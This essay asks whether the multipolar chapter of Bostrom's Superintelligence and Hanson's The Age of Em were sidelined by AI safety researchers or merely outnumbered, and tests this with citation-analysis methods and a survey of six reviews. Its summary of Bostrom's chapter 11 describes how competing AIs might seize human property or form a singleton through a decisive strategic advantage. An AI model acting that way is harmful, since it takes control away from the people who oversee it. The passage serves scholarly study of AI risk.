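# Were the Multipolar Parts of Superintelligence and The Age of Em Ignored or Outnumbered?

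## What do the two books say about a world with many powerful AIs, and what is in dispute?

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) are two of the best-known books about what happens once machines can do human mental work. Bostrom, a philosopher who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, wrote mainly about the danger that a machine far more intelligent than people would pursue goals its makers never intended. Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and a research associate of the same institute, described a society of software copies of human brains. Both men wrote about a future in which many powerful artificial minds compete and trade with one another, though it takes up one chapter of Bostrom's book and all of Hanson's.

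The books matter to a dispute about AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophe. Critics charge that the field grew up around a single picture, in which one superintelligent machine maximizes some goal and takes over the world. They say this picture led researchers to neglect the dangers of many AIs interacting, along with structural risks, where competition and institutions cause harm even if no single system has bad goals. A recent and fairly mild form of this neglect charge appears in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), the transcript of a talk at a workshop in San Diego in December 2025. The speaker calls the single-AI story the standard one and says that the world of many AIs is "still fairly underexplored". The same passage mentions *The Age of Em*, so the complaint is that too little work followed, not that nobody had written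 on the subject. The speaker does not make the stronger half of the charge, that the single-AI picture caused the gap.

The two books answer the critics only if people read what they say about competing AIs and did something with it. One of the books is a central text in the field and has a chapter on competing superintelligences, so the field can hardly have been unaware of the idea. But if readers skipped that chapter, that would fit the critics' charge rather well.

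### The terms

Bostrom uses *singleton* for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. Its defining feature is the ability to solve all major global coordination problems, so a world democracy or a set of effectively enforced global norms would qualify, as well as an AI dictatorship. In a *multipolar scenario*, no single AI, project or agent controls the world, and many powerful agents interact. A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let one project or AI take complete control of the world.

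The *control problem* is how to make a superintelligent AI do what its makers intend. It remains when there are many AIs, because whoever builds each one still has to get it to behave. An *em* is Hanson's word for a whole brain emulation, a computer model of a particular human brain that reproduces its connections closely enough to have the same mental habits as the original person.

### Where the multipolar chapter stands in *Superintelligence*

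Chapter 11, "Multipolar scenarios", comes after Bostrom has given reasons, in chapter 5, to expect that one project may win outright. His argument depends on the speed of the "takeoff", the passage from human-level to strongly superhuman machine intelligence. If a takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the leading project will almost certainly finish before any other begins. If it lasts years or decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. If it takes months, either outcome is possible. Bostrom thought a fast or medium takeoff more likely than a slow one.

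Even if two takeoffs overlap, one project can still win. Suppose each takeoff lasts a year, with nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The crossover is the point beyond which the system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone outside it does. If one project starts six months before its rival, it finishes while the rival is still three months short of the crossover, and can use the gap to disable it. For comparison, Bostrom looked at six strategic technologies of the twentieth century, including the fission bomb and the satellite launcher, and found that the leader was ahead of the nearest follower by one to sixty months.

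Chapters 9, 10, 12 and 13 cover the control problem, so the multipolar chapter, chapter 11, sits in the middle of the control material. It fills 26 of the hardback's 260 pages of main text, or 10%, according to the contents list from the bookseller Better World Books. Katja Grace (2015) called this a small space in *Superintelligence 17*, a post for an online reading group. The four control chapters fill 75 pages, or 29%. The multipolar chapter takes up the same proportion of the paperback, 32 of 320 pages, according to the contents list at obalkyknih.cz.

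The count is a little crude. Chapter 14 has a section on races between AI projects, which involve many actors but mostly take place before any superintelligence exists. About a third of chapter 11 covers how a multipolar world might still turn into a singleton. Only about 17 pages describe what living in a multipolar world would be like.

### Wages, capital and population

Bostrom opens the chapter with two reasons for caring about multipolar outcomes. Some people might hope that a society of AIs would ease the control problem by keeping each member in check, and such a world might also arise without anyone aiming for it. He adds that a singleton's behavior depends almost entirely on its values, so it is hard to predict without knowing them. When many agents interact, their interactions limit what can happen, so forecasters can also use game theory, economics and evolutionary theory.

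Bostrom bases his economic analysis on a type of model that he credits chiefly to Hanson. It assumes little regulation, strong property rights and a moderately rapid arrival of cheap digital minds. Under the heading "Of horses and men", he argues that if a machine can do nearly any job better than a person, and its owner can copy it quickly, wages fall towards the cost of running the machine, which may be far less than a human needs to stay alive. He compares human workers to horses, which carriages and ploughs made more productive until cars and tractors replaced them. The number of horses in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million in the early 1950s.

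Unlike horses, people own capital. Owners of capital have long received about 30% of world income and workers the other 70%. If machines count as capital and do all the work, capital's share approaches 100% of a vastly larger total. Humanity could therefore become extremely rich while earning no wages. Many individuals would start with nothing to invest (Bostrom notes that 30% of the population in Denmark and Sweden report negative wealth), but pensions, charity or taxes could support them at a small cost relative to the new wealth.

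All this assumes a constant population, which may not hold over a longer period, and software can double its numbers in minutes. Bostrom explores the consequences by imagining clans that own property and choose their own policies on saving and reproduction. If a clan's capital grows at a rate *g* and its membership at a rate *n*, wealth per member grows at roughly *g* − *n*, so a clan gets richer per head as long as it holds *n* below *g*. If it reproduces without limit, its members get poorer until they die almost as fast as new ones appear, which brings *n* back down to *g* and leaves everyone in the clan at bare subsistence. If the clans that limit their growth have to support the offspring of those that don't, the poverty spreads, and in the limiting case every member of every clan lives at subsistence. Economists call this condition Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798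 that population growth would press wages down to that level.

Machines would probably also earn better returns on their capital than human investors, and so come to own nearly the whole economy. With secure property rights, total human wealth might still grow, even if nobody solved the control problem. But Bostrom adds that the machines might find ways to take human property, and at digital speeds they could do so before humans had time to react.

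### Life among the machines

The middle of the chapter, "Life in an algorithmic economy", is about the machines' welfare, which could matter more than human welfare if the machines are conscious and vastly more numerous. Bostrom doubts it would make much difference whether they were slaves or free workers. A free worker on a subsistence wage would spend it all on upkeep, and a slave's owner would pay for the same upkeep. Either way, investors would copy the workers most willing to serve.

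Copying also makes workers disposable. An emulation that needs sleep costs money while it sleeps, so an employer might delete it in the evening and start a rested copy the next morning. Many workers would live for one subjective day. They might be happy or wretched, depending on which mood is most productive. Bostrom sees no good way to predict whether that would be joyful eagerness or an anxious fixation on avoiding mistakes.

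He then describes a worse outcome, in which emulations that hand over parts of their thinking to specialized modules (one for arithmetic, say, another for conversation) would outcompete those that do everything themselves. After enough rounds of this, the economy might contain no conscious minds, only very complex machinery, with nobody there to enjoy what it produces. He calls this a "Disneyland without children".

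Bostrom claims only that nothing guarantees that what people value will remain useful to competing digital minds. Humans evolved under fierce competition and still have music, humour and friendship, but he replies that many such behaviours probably survived because they are hard-to-fake signals of health, status or loyalty. A digital mind could prove its qualities with less effort by letting an auditor test it or inspect its source code. Much extravagant display in nature also comes from sexual selection, which copying would make irrelevant, and some of it was never worth having.

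*When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* is more hopeful on this point. It argues that competition itself produced affection, fairness and anger at cheats, because groups that cooperate beat loners, and that a society of AIs might evolve similar values. It lists conditions for this, including roughly equal power, repeated dealings, and limits on computing power that keep agents from calculating the best moment for every betrayal. AIs might fail to meet several of these conditions. The disagreement with Bostrom is therefore largely about which conditions would hold among digital minds, and neither side has evidence about such minds to settle it.

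### How a multipolar world could end

At the end of the chapter, Bostrom considers whether a singleton might form later and describes three routes. In one, a further breakthrough follows the arrival of superintelligence, for example when emulated researchers invent self-improving AI. If research by then runs thousands of times faster than before, a lead of a few days may be enough for a decisive strategic advantage, unless rivals can copy the breakthrough just as fast.

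Another route depends on the size of organizations. Big firms and states lose efficiency because their members pursue their own interests. Carl Shulman, in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that competition among emulations would favour groups of related copies whose members sacrifice themselves for the group. Bostrom extends the argument to any AIs that share a final goal, since organizations staffed by them could keep growing past the size at which human ones stop. Making such a group requires a partial solution to the control problem, because its creator must be able to give many agents the same goal, even if the creator can't choose which goal.

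The powers might also agree by treaty to set up a common enforcer. A body strong enough to enforce a treaty between superintelligent rivals would in effect be a singleton. Bargaining over the treaty's terms could become hostile, because a machine that can verifiably commit itself could announce that it will accept no less than 99% of the gains, leaving the others to accept 1% or get nothing. Bostrom sees no clear reason why hard bargaining would long delay an agreement that the parties were eventually going to reach. If they were never going to agree, they might fight, and either the winners would form a singleton or the conflict would continue indefinitely.

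Bostrom ends chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* by saying that multipolarity, even if it lasted, would not guarantee a good outcome, and that coordination problems would add to the unsolved control problem. He then proposes to return to the question of how to keep "a single superintelligent AI" safe, so readers who left chapter 11 for the control chapters were doing what he suggested.

### *The Age of Em*

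Hanson's scenario has no such endpoint. His book came out in June 2016, and a longer, revised paperback followed two years later. The book supposes that sometime in the next century or so, engineers learn to scan human brains and run them cheaply as software emulations, or ems. Anyone with suitable hardware can copy an em and run it faster or slower than a human mind. Brains remain poorly understood, so nobody can usefully redesign an em beyond a limited set of tweaks. When the first ems appear, other kinds of AI are less than halfway to human ability, so employers want em labour for a substantial period. Critics have disputed several of these premises.

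Given the premises, Hanson works out the rest by applying standard results from physics, economics and the other social sciences. When a detail is uncertain, he picks the value that seems most likely, or one simple enough to analyse, so he usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation.

Hanson's prediction about wages is much like the one in Bostrom's chapter. As long as a job pays more than it costs to run another em, someone has a reason to make another copy to fill it, and the extra competition pushes pay down. Hanson estimates that once about 1,000 scanned humans compete for jobs and engineers have about 1,000 useful tweaks, almost all wages fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of an em's hardware and utilities. A passage of the book quoted at Econlib adds the conditions that enough ems are willing to copy themselves and that they don't organize to avoid competing.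 In *Book review* (2016), Peter McCluskey asks whether typical pay is 50% above subsistence or 1%, and a reply beneath it, evidently from Hanson, gives a guess of 10%.

Ems are poor only in this economic sense. They need not suffer hunger, pain or sickness, and they spend their leisure in luxurious virtual surroundings, though they have little of it, since a working day might last twelve subjective hours. Copies called "spurs", which begin at the start of a working day and end or retire by its close, do most em work. Hanson expects ems to see a spur's end as time they choose not to remember, rather than as a death. Most wages go to the thousand or so most productive "clans", each made up of all the copies of one original person. Clans do much of what families, banks and political parties do now, and their shifting coalitions may dominate the politics of em firms and cities.

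Ems also run at different speeds, and faster ems have higher status, which gives the society something like classes. The cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed over a very wide range, so employers choose the speed to suit the job, and managers and programmers run fast. The typical em thinks about 1,000 times as fast as a human. A robot body that it could control naturally would be a few millimetres tall at most, and two such ems can meet in virtual reality without noticeable delay only if their hardware is within about 15 kilometres of each other.

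The em economy doubles every few weeks, mainly because factories can make workers as quickly as other equipment. Hanson estimates that the era lasts a year or two, which an em running at the typical speed experiences as one or two thousand years. Humans have only a marginal role. In MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, he says that they must all retire quickly, but that as a group they are rich and keep getting richer.

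Bostrom and Hanson both think the emulation era would be short. Bostrom's reason is that millions or even trillions of copies of the best researchers could be working on AI that would replace them. He then moves on to what comes after the era, while Hanson describes in detail how ems train for jobs, choose mates, run courts and fight wars.

Hanson's purpose is to forecast. He concedes that readers may find the em world troubling, and compares them to parents tempted to disown their children, who ought to look closely at how the children live before deciding. In a passage that Grace (2015) reprinted for the reading group in *Superintelligence 18*, he says his first job is "to help you see them clearly". If readers still reject the em world after that, he doesn't claim they are wrong.

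This difference in purpose limits any comparison of the two books' reception. Chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* is a step in an argument about how to avoid catastrophe, so anyone who engages with that argument has some reason to address the chapter. *The Age of Em* is a social forecast, and a researcher trying to make an AI system safe might not cite it because the research had nothing to do with the wages or cities of emulated people.

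## Which signs would separate neglect caused by a framing from mere outnumbering?

If AI safety researchers paid little attention to Bostrom's chapter 11 and to *The Age of Em*, that would fit the neglect charge, but it would also fit two more ordinary explanations. Testing the charge requires finding where the three explanations predict different things.

The critics blame a framing, a picture of the problem inherited from earlier writers that determines which questions look relevant. Readers who think of AI risk as one machine taking over the world will see a chapter on wages and population growth among competing machines as a digression, and may skip it without deciding that it's wrong. This is *sidelining*, where material gets less attention than its size or merits would earn because the framing makes it look irrelevant.

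*Outnumbering* requires no such blind spot. Readers take in the multipolar material and argue with it at a normal rate, but it remains a small part of the field because many more people write about the control problem. *Reasoned rejection* means that readers considered many-AI scenarios and argued for working on something else because the scenarios are unlikely, temporary, or hard to do anything about. Even if their arguments were bad, these readers didn't overlook the scenarios.

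| Where to look | Sidelining | Outnumbering | Reasoned rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviews | Reviewers skip the chapter, or use it only to explain how one AI ends up in control | Reviewers cover it about as often as other chapters of its length | Reviewers mention it and say why they set it aside |
| Readers' comments | People who comment on the neighbouring chapters fall silent at this one | The usual number of comments for its length, with real disagreement about its content | Comments arguing that such worlds are unlikely, brief or intractable |
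| Citations | Authors cite the book only for claims about a single AI, even in papers about many AIs | Authors who write about many AIs cite the chapter, but there are few such authors | Authors cite the chapter in order to argue against its importance |
| Funding | Funders pass over proposals on many AIs without giving a reason | Funders support such proposals at the usual rate, but receive few | Funders explain why they expect other work to do more good |
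| Reading lists | Teachers assign the chapters on either side and leave this one out | Teachers include it among many more readings on control | Teachers leave it out or make it optional, and say why |
| Replies to people who raise the subject | "That isn't AI safety", or an answer that assumes a single AI | Pointers to existing work, and a wish for more | The arguments again, with changes of mind when a premise fails |

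### Ignored or refuted

Sidelining and reasoned rejection can both leave a subject with few citations, but they differ in whether anybody argued against it. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, checked for this in research on the claim that β amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, also builds up in and injures the muscles of people with a disease called inclusion body myositis. Greenberg collected every English-language paper on the claim in PubMed, the main index of medical research, and found 242 papers and 675 citations supporting their statements. Ten of the papers reported original data on whether the protein was present in the muscles. Four supported the claim and six weakened or refuted it, but the four supporting papers received 94% of the 214 citations to the original data.

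Two of the six unwelcome papers came from the same laboratory as all four popular ones, so the citing authors weren't simply trusting a well-known group. Greenberg found no paper that criticised the data in the six; later authors just left them out. If those authors had cited the six and explained what was wrong with them, that would count as reasoned rejection, even if the explanation was weak. Greenberg also simulated a network in which every supportive statement acknowledged the critical findings available at the time. In that network, five of the six neglected papers ranked among the authorities on the subject.

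The same approach has found similar behaviour elsewhere. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes an analysis of 51 studies of an operation that removes secondary tumours from the lungs. These studies cited one another heavily, but an article that questioned whether the operation works received only two citations.

In medical cases like these, ten papers that looked for the same protein in the same disease are all relevant to anyone writing about it, so it's fair to expect authors to cite both sides. But a researcher trying to make one AI follow instructions may have had no more use for Bostrom's chapter on competing AIs than for his chapter on the possible paths to superintelligence.

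Reasons can also drop out as people pass a conclusion along. Greenberg also traced the claim that the protein accumulates before other abnormalities appear, which began as a hypothesis but which later papers stated as fact, citing papers that had only suggested it. Bostrom's view that one project may well win outright depends on how fast the takeoff goes, and it could come to be repeated without that condition. A reader in 2014 might have weighed the argument and put chapter 11 aside, while a student a few years later might have absorbed only the conclusion. Both would cite the chapter equally rarely, although the reader rejected it for a reason and the student came closer to sidelining it.

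### Why a raw count cannot decide

Suppose that 40 out of 1,000 AI safety papers are about worlds with many AIs. A framing could have kept the number that low, but so could a rush of researchers into the control problem or a good argument that multipolar worlds won't last. We can't tell which explanation is right from the low number alone, because it fits all three. LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion of AI safety takes place, has a topic page called *Multipolar Scenarios* that names *Superintelligence* as a book featuring such scenarios and lists posts about them. Anyone can count those posts, but the total means little without some idea of how many to expect.

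People who study citation bias get around this by dividing an article's citations by the number of later papers that could have cited it. *Selective citation in the literature on swimming in chlorinated water* examines research on whether swimming pools contribute to childhood asthma. The most cited article, from 2003, had 26 citations, which was 76% of its possible citations. An article from 2011 had only 11, but that was 92% of its possible citations because only 12 later papers could have cited it.

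For a chapter in a book, the nearest equivalent is a *proportional baseline*, the attention the chapter would get if attention matched its share of the book. By that standard, chapter 11 should receive about 10% of the discussion of *Superintelligence* and the four control chapters 29%. A review with three paragraphs on control for every paragraph on multipolar worlds would be roughly proportional, even though most readers would remember the part about control.

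A small sample can contain no mention of a chapter purely by chance. If someone collects 20 passages about the book, and each has a 10% chance of concerning chapter 11, there is about a 12% chance that none of them will (0.9 to the power of 20). With 40 passages, that chance falls to 1.5%.

Page share measures only size, but the definition of sidelining also mentions merit. Geneticists can assess attention and importance separately. *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues, 2018) compared how much biologists publish on each human gene with separate evidence of its importance, such as whether people tolerate losing it. The most studied genes were about three to five times as likely to show such evidence, but they received 13 times as much attention as the least studied. Attention therefore followed importance, but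 was out of proportion to it. Nobody has a comparable measure of how much multipolar worlds matter, so page share has to stand in for one.

### What else moves attention away from the baseline

A paper's position in a list affects how much attention it gets, even when the order carries no information. The National Bureau of Economic Research sends economists a weekly email listing new working papers in effectively random order. In *It's Good to Be First*, Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues (2017) found that people were about 30% more likely to view, download and later cite the paper at the top. The researchers suggest that busy readers skim the first few entries and stop.

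Readers of books also give up partway. The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg estimated roughly how far they get from the passages that Kindle users highlight most, assuming that people stop highlighting when they stop reading. According to IBTimes UK's *Steven Hawking's a Brief History of Time*, the "most unread" book on his list was Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, with a score of 2.4%. Ellenberg said the method was for entertainment and not remotely scientific, so the number deserves little weight, but it is reasonable to worry that readers stop early. Chapter 11 begins about 60% of the way through *Superintelligence*, so a reader who stopped halfway never saw it.

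If chapter 11 got little attention because it comes late in the book, when readers are tired, then chapters 12 and 13 should have got at most as much. Fatigue would be enough to explain a steady decline in attention from chapter 9 to chapter 13, but not a drop at chapter 11 followed by a recovery at chapter 12.

The author's own thesis is harder to correct for. A reviewer who has a thousand words to report Bostrom's main argument, which is about a single AI, will give chapter 11 fewer than a hundred and still summarize the book accurately. If that emphasis counts as a framing, it is Bostrom's, and the review doesn't show whether the reviewer could think beyond it.

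A main thesis doesn't always crowd out everything else in a book. In *How Influential is Brooks' Law?*, McCain and Salvucci (2005) used citation context analysis to study how journal articles cite *The Mythical Man-Month*, Frederick Brooks' 1975 book about managing large software projects. They collected the sentences around each citation, 574 passages from 497 articles, and sorted them by the idea the citing author had taken from the book. They could match 513 passages to the original book's contents. Only 23% of these were about Brooks' Law, which holds that adding people to a late project makes it later. Another 15% described the book in general terms, often as a classic, and the rest were spread over ten other subjects. At the low end, the "second system effect", an early description of feature creep, accounted for 6 of the 513 passages. An idea can evidently be cited that rarely without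 a framing having suppressed it, or at least without anyone having suggested that one did.

The citing authors' disciplines also made a difference. Brooks' remarks on keeping a design coherent accounted for 12% of the passages in computer science journals but only 5% in software engineering journals. *How influential is Brooks' Law?* (2006), the journal version of the study, adds that interest in the book spread to management over time. Similarly, an economist reviewing *Superintelligence* is more likely than a philosopher to dwell on the pages about wages. Reviews could miss chapter 11 because editors happened to ask mostly philosophers to write them.

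Comparing chapters within one book at least keeps the author's reputation constant, which a comparison between the two books can't do because they have different authors. Reputation matters because *Selective citation in scientific literature*, a study of research on the chemical bisphenol A, concludes that factors such as an author's authority did more than the quality of the evidence to shape what was known about it. *The Age of Em* has no chapters to use as a baseline, since the whole book is about a world of many minds, so it is more useful to ask what readers thought the book was about.

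### Ten reviewers who all skip the same chapter

Imagine a reviewer who has room to discuss 5 of the 15 chapters of *Superintelligence* and picks them at random. Any given chapter has a probability of 5/15 of getting in, so the reviewer misses it with probability 2/3. If several reviewers choose independently, the probability that they all miss it is 2/3 multiplied by itself once for each reviewer:

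- six reviewers: (2/3)⁶ ≈ 0.09, or 9%
- ten reviewers: (2/3)¹⁰ ≈ 0.02, or 2%

If ten reviewers all passed over chapter 11, something probably steered them away from it. But the 2% rules out only the possibility that they chose at random, which nobody believed.

Real reviewers favour openings, conclusions and the author's main claim. If those habits cut each reviewer's chance of discussing chapter 11 from a third to a tenth, six reviewers all miss it 53% of the time and ten all miss it 35% of the time. Reviewers also read the same publicity material and one another's reviews. Suppose there is a one in four chance that an influential early summary leaves the chapter out and everyone follows it, and that otherwise each reviewer independently has a one in three chance of discussing it. All ten then miss the chapter about 26% of the time, nearly always because of the shared summary.

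It also matters whether a critic picks out a chapter before or after reading the reviews. If six reviewers chose chapters at random, all of them would miss an average of 15 × 0.09, or about 1.3, chapters. A critic who noticed after reading the six reviews that nobody mentioned a certain chapter, and then invented a reason, would be explaining something that often happens by chance. The neglect charge avoids this problem because it specifies the multipolar material in advance.

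### How much a sign is worth

A sign supports sidelining only to the extent that it is more likely under sidelining than under the alternatives. Statisticians call the ratio of these probabilities a likelihood ratio. The numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose that most AI safety papers in a given year assume a single AI, and say the probability of this is 0.6 under sidelining and 0.5 under outnumbering. The likelihood ratio is 1.2, which raises even odds to only 55% for sidelining. Suppose instead that several researchers have published detailed objections to the economics of chapter 11. People rarely write at length against something they consider irrelevant, so say the probability of this is 0.1 under sidelining and 0.4 under outnumbering. That favours outnumbering by four to one, which raises even odds to 80% for outnumbering.

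Reasoned rejection could also produce detailed objections, say with a probability of 0.5. If all three explanations started out equally likely, sidelining is now at 10%, outnumbering at 40% and reasoned rejection at 50%. The objections count heavily against the neglect charge but hardly help to choose between the other two explanations. Choosing between those requires looking at what the objections were. An argument that machine wages would settle above subsistence engages with the chapter in the ordinary way, whereas an argument that the whole period would be over in a year is a reason to skip it.

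Multiplying such ratios together is valid only if the signs are independent given each explanation, and here they mostly aren't. Twenty independent signs, each with a ratio of 1.2, would favour sidelining by about 38 to 1. But if the signs are twenty reading lists, and nineteen teachers copied theirs from the twentieth, they count as one sign with a ratio of 1.2. Reviews, comments, citations and grants in a small field come from people who know each other and read the same things, so a long list of weak signs provides much less evidence than its length suggests.

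### Absorption

Counting citations can also overstate engagement, because it can't distinguish engagement from *absorption*, where a text uses the multipolar material only as a step towards a claim about a singleton. For example, an author may cite chapter 11 but take from it only the conclusion that a single AI will end up in charge.

Greenberg found a similar but more extreme case. One team had looked for β amyloid and its parent protein in five patients, found neither in three, and found them in only a few fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited this result as confirming the claim. Greenberg calls this "citation diversion", where an author cites a finding but alters its meaning, and calculated that over the next ten years those three citations contributed to 7,848 chains of supporting citations.

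Absorption needn't involve distortion, since an author who cites chapter 11 for its account of the transition to a singleton is citing it correctly. The proportional baseline can also be applied within the chapter. About a third of its pages are on that transition, so if roughly a third of the citations concern it, readers are drawing on the chapter evenly. If six authors cite the chapter, all for the transition, the probability under even treatment is (1/3)⁶, or about one in 700. Correlation between their choices would raise that figure, as it does for reviewers, but it would have to be strong to make the result unremarkable.

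Detecting absorption requires reading the sentences around each citation, as McCain and Salvucci did, and sorting them by what the citing author used: the wages, the population dynamics, the fate of the machines, the transition to a singleton, or nothing in particular. Two people should sort them separately. McCain and Salvucci's coders agreed about 90% of the time, but their categories were probably easier to tell apart than these.

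Many citations are also second-hand. In Greenberg's network, 63% of citation chains ran through a single review article, which contained no original data on the claim. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* traces citations for two common beliefs about irrigation through networks of 764 and 2,926 documents. It counts how many chains end in a document that never makes the claim or makes it without a source. If one popular summary of *Superintelligence* presented the multipolar chapter as a brief stage before a singleton, dozens of later authors could repeat that description without having opened the book. The framing would then be real, but it would come mainly from the summary.

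### Late recognition

Attention can arrive late, and the timing is evidence about what held it back. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, looked for papers that went almost unnoticed for years and then became popular. They gave each paper a score, B, by comparing its citations with a straight line drawn from its first year to its best year. If the paper received *c*ₜ citations in year *t*, the line stands at *ℓ*ₜ in that year, and the best year is *m*, then

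B = Σ (*ℓ*ₜ − *c*ₜ) / max(1, *c*ₜ), summed from *t* = 0 to *t* = *m*.

A paper whose yearly citations climb steadily to their peak stays on the line and scores 0. If a paper instead receives one citation a year from year 0 to year 9 and then 21 in year 10, the line starts at 1 and rises by 2 a year. The gaps are then 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 18, which sum to a score of 90. A longer sleep and a sharper awakening both raise the score.

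Ke and colleagues calculated B for more than 22 million papers and found a long, continuous range of scores, with no natural break between the sleepers and the rest. To see whether chance could produce the high scores, they randomly shuffled the citations in a set of physics papers while preserving time order. The highest score in the shuffled data was 30, whereas a 1951 physics paper scored 1,722 in the real data. A model in which popular papers attract still more citations didn't reproduce the pattern either. Delayed recognition is therefore fairly common, and an author's fame doesn't prevent it. A 1935 paper on quantum mechanics by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen is among the top 15 and didn't awaken until 1994.

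Outsiders revived most of the extreme cases. Among the 1,000 papers with the highest scores, about 80% received at least three quarters of their citations from other disciplines. If the multipolar material had been sidelined, we would expect roughly the same pattern, with a sudden rise in interest led by people who never shared the single-AI picture. If it was merely outnumbered, citations to the chapter should grow in step with the field. If it was rejected by argument, interest should return when one of the argument's premises weakens, for instance when more people come to expect a slow takeoff, and the returning authors should give that as their reason.

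This test has three problems. If many AI systems begin to trade and negotiate in the real world, people will look for anything written on the subject, whatever kept them away before. *Superintelligence* is also only twelve years old, and many of the neglected papers that Ke and colleagues found took more than fifty years to attract attention. Finally, citation databases generally don't record which chapter of a book was cited, so a score for chapter 11 would require sorting the citations by hand, year by year.

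### What gets written and what gets taken up

Nearly everything so far concerns how readers treat existing work, but a framing might act earlier, by influencing what researchers choose to write. Researchers who think of AI risk as a single machine may never start a paper about twenty competing ones. The few papers on that subject could then get fair treatment, with a normal share of reviews, citations and objections. Every test of take-up would point to outnumbering, which would correctly describe how readers behaved but miss that the framing had caused the shortage of papers.

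Separating neglect caused by a framing from mere outnumbering is the hardest part of this inquiry, and genetics shows what it would take. In *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024) investigated at what stage biologists abandon little-known genes. They used experiments that measure thousands of genes at once, which produce a list of candidates before anyone chooses among them. In 148 studies of gene activity, the experiments flagged 18,295 genes. The titles and abstracts mentioned 161 of these, which were already much better studied than the rest. Papers that later cited the studies also favoured well-known genes, but the main loss happened when researchers wrote up their results, before other scientists had read them.

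Richardson and colleagues then tested one possible good reason for rejecting obscure genes, that papers about them might attract fewer citations. They found evidence against it. In biomedical research as a whole, such papers tend to attract more citations. Among large-scale experiments, the difference was too small to detect, so those authors had little to gain or lose by featuring obscure genes.

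AI safety has no equivalent of the 18,295 genes. Nobody has a list of the questions researchers would have asked if they had never heard of a singleton, so we can't calculate what share of them were never asked.

Even the reasons people give are hard to take at face value. One reason for setting a subject aside is that it's difficult to work on, and there is some support for this in genetics, where Stoeger and colleagues could predict the number of publications on a gene fairly well from physical and biological properties that make it easier to study. But history mattered too, since the 16% of genes that scientists had reported on by 1991 still accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015. *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility* points out that the two are hard to separate, because some of the things that make a gene look tractable, such as how thoroughly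 databases describe it, result from earlier research. Multipolar scenarios might likewise look intractable partly because few people have developed methods for them.

*What are the top priorities in a slow takeoff* is a question on the Effective Altruism Forum. Its author is "at least half-persuaded" that many AIs will arrive gradually, but has much less idea what to do in such a world than in one with a fast takeoff and a single winner. The post is compatible with two explanations. A defender of the neglect charge could say that years of work on the single-AI picture produced a ready list of priorities for that world only. Someone who favours reasoned rejection could say that the list for a slow takeoff is short because there is less to be done.

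*The Age of Em* is some evidence on this point, since Hanson wrote it while attached to Bostrom's institute and the single-AI picture clearly didn't stop him. Rejected grant applications, abandoned drafts and researchers' accounts of why they changed topic could show whether it stopped other people, but most of those records are private.

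## Did reviewers of Superintelligence discuss its multipolar chapter?

Most didn't. Of six long reviews from 2014 and 2015, five never mention the multipolar chapter, chapter 11, and the sixth gives it one sentence. All six discuss the control problem and use at least some of the ideas in chapter 7, which is only ten pages long.

Chapter 7 makes two claims about the goals of a superintelligent machine. The *orthogonality thesis* is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant machine's only goal might be to make paperclips. The *instrumental convergence thesis* is that machines with very different final goals would still pursue many of the same intermediate goals, such as survival and getting resources.

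Two of the reviews appeared within months of the book. Häggström's *Superintelligence review* (2014) is his translation of a piece he wrote for the Swedish magazine *Axess*. *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, is the most critical of the early reviews. The other four came out in 2015. Thorn's *Nick Bostrom, Superintelligence* appeared in the philosophy journal *Minds and Machines*, Brundage's *Taking Superintelligence Seriously* in *Futures*, and Dan Gordon's *Machine Smart* in the policy magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*. Ben Goertzel, who builds AI systems and disagrees with much of the book, wrote a very long response, *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*, for the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*.

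In the table, "mentioned" means a review touches on the material without explaining it, "summarized" means it explains the material and broadly accepts it, and "argued with" means it disputes the reasoning or tries to improve on it.

| Reviewer | Venue and year | Chapter 11 (multipolar) | Chapter 7 (what machines want) | Chapters 9, 10, 12, 13 (control) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Häggström | *Axess*, 2014 | Absent | Summarized | Summarized |
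| Davis | New York University web page, 2014 | Absent | Mentioned | Argued with |
| Thorn | *Minds and Machines*, 2015 | Mentioned | Summarized | Argued with |
| Brundage | *Futures*, 2015 | Absent | Summarized | Summarized |
| Gordon | *Issues in Science and Technology*, 2015 | Absent | Mentioned | Argued with |
| Goertzel | *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, 2015 | Absent | Argued with | Argued with |

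These six reviews are not a random sample. They are long and free to read in full online, and most are by academics or AI researchers. None ran in a newspaper, although the MetaFilter thread *Artificial Intelligence as an existential threat* lists reviews by *The Economist*, CNN, the *Financial Times*, *The Guardian* and *The Telegraph*. Newspaper reviewers have less space, so they would be more likely to skip the chapter, but they might also prefer to write about falling wages than about decision theory.

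A seventh review, in the journal *Philosophy* (2015), quotes chapter 11 (p. 176) only to conclude that plurality gives way to a singleton. None of the other six reviews treats the chapter as part of an argument about a single AI.

### Where the chapter would have fitted

Thorn was the only reviewer who had to say something about every chapter, because he planned to teach the book one chapter a week and used his review to outline the course. His chapter-by-chapter summary is about 1,100 words. Chapter 11 gets 35 of them (3%), although it has 10% of the pages. The four control chapters get about 310 words (28%), close to their 29% share of the pages. Chapter 7 gets about 15% of the words and has 4% of the pages.

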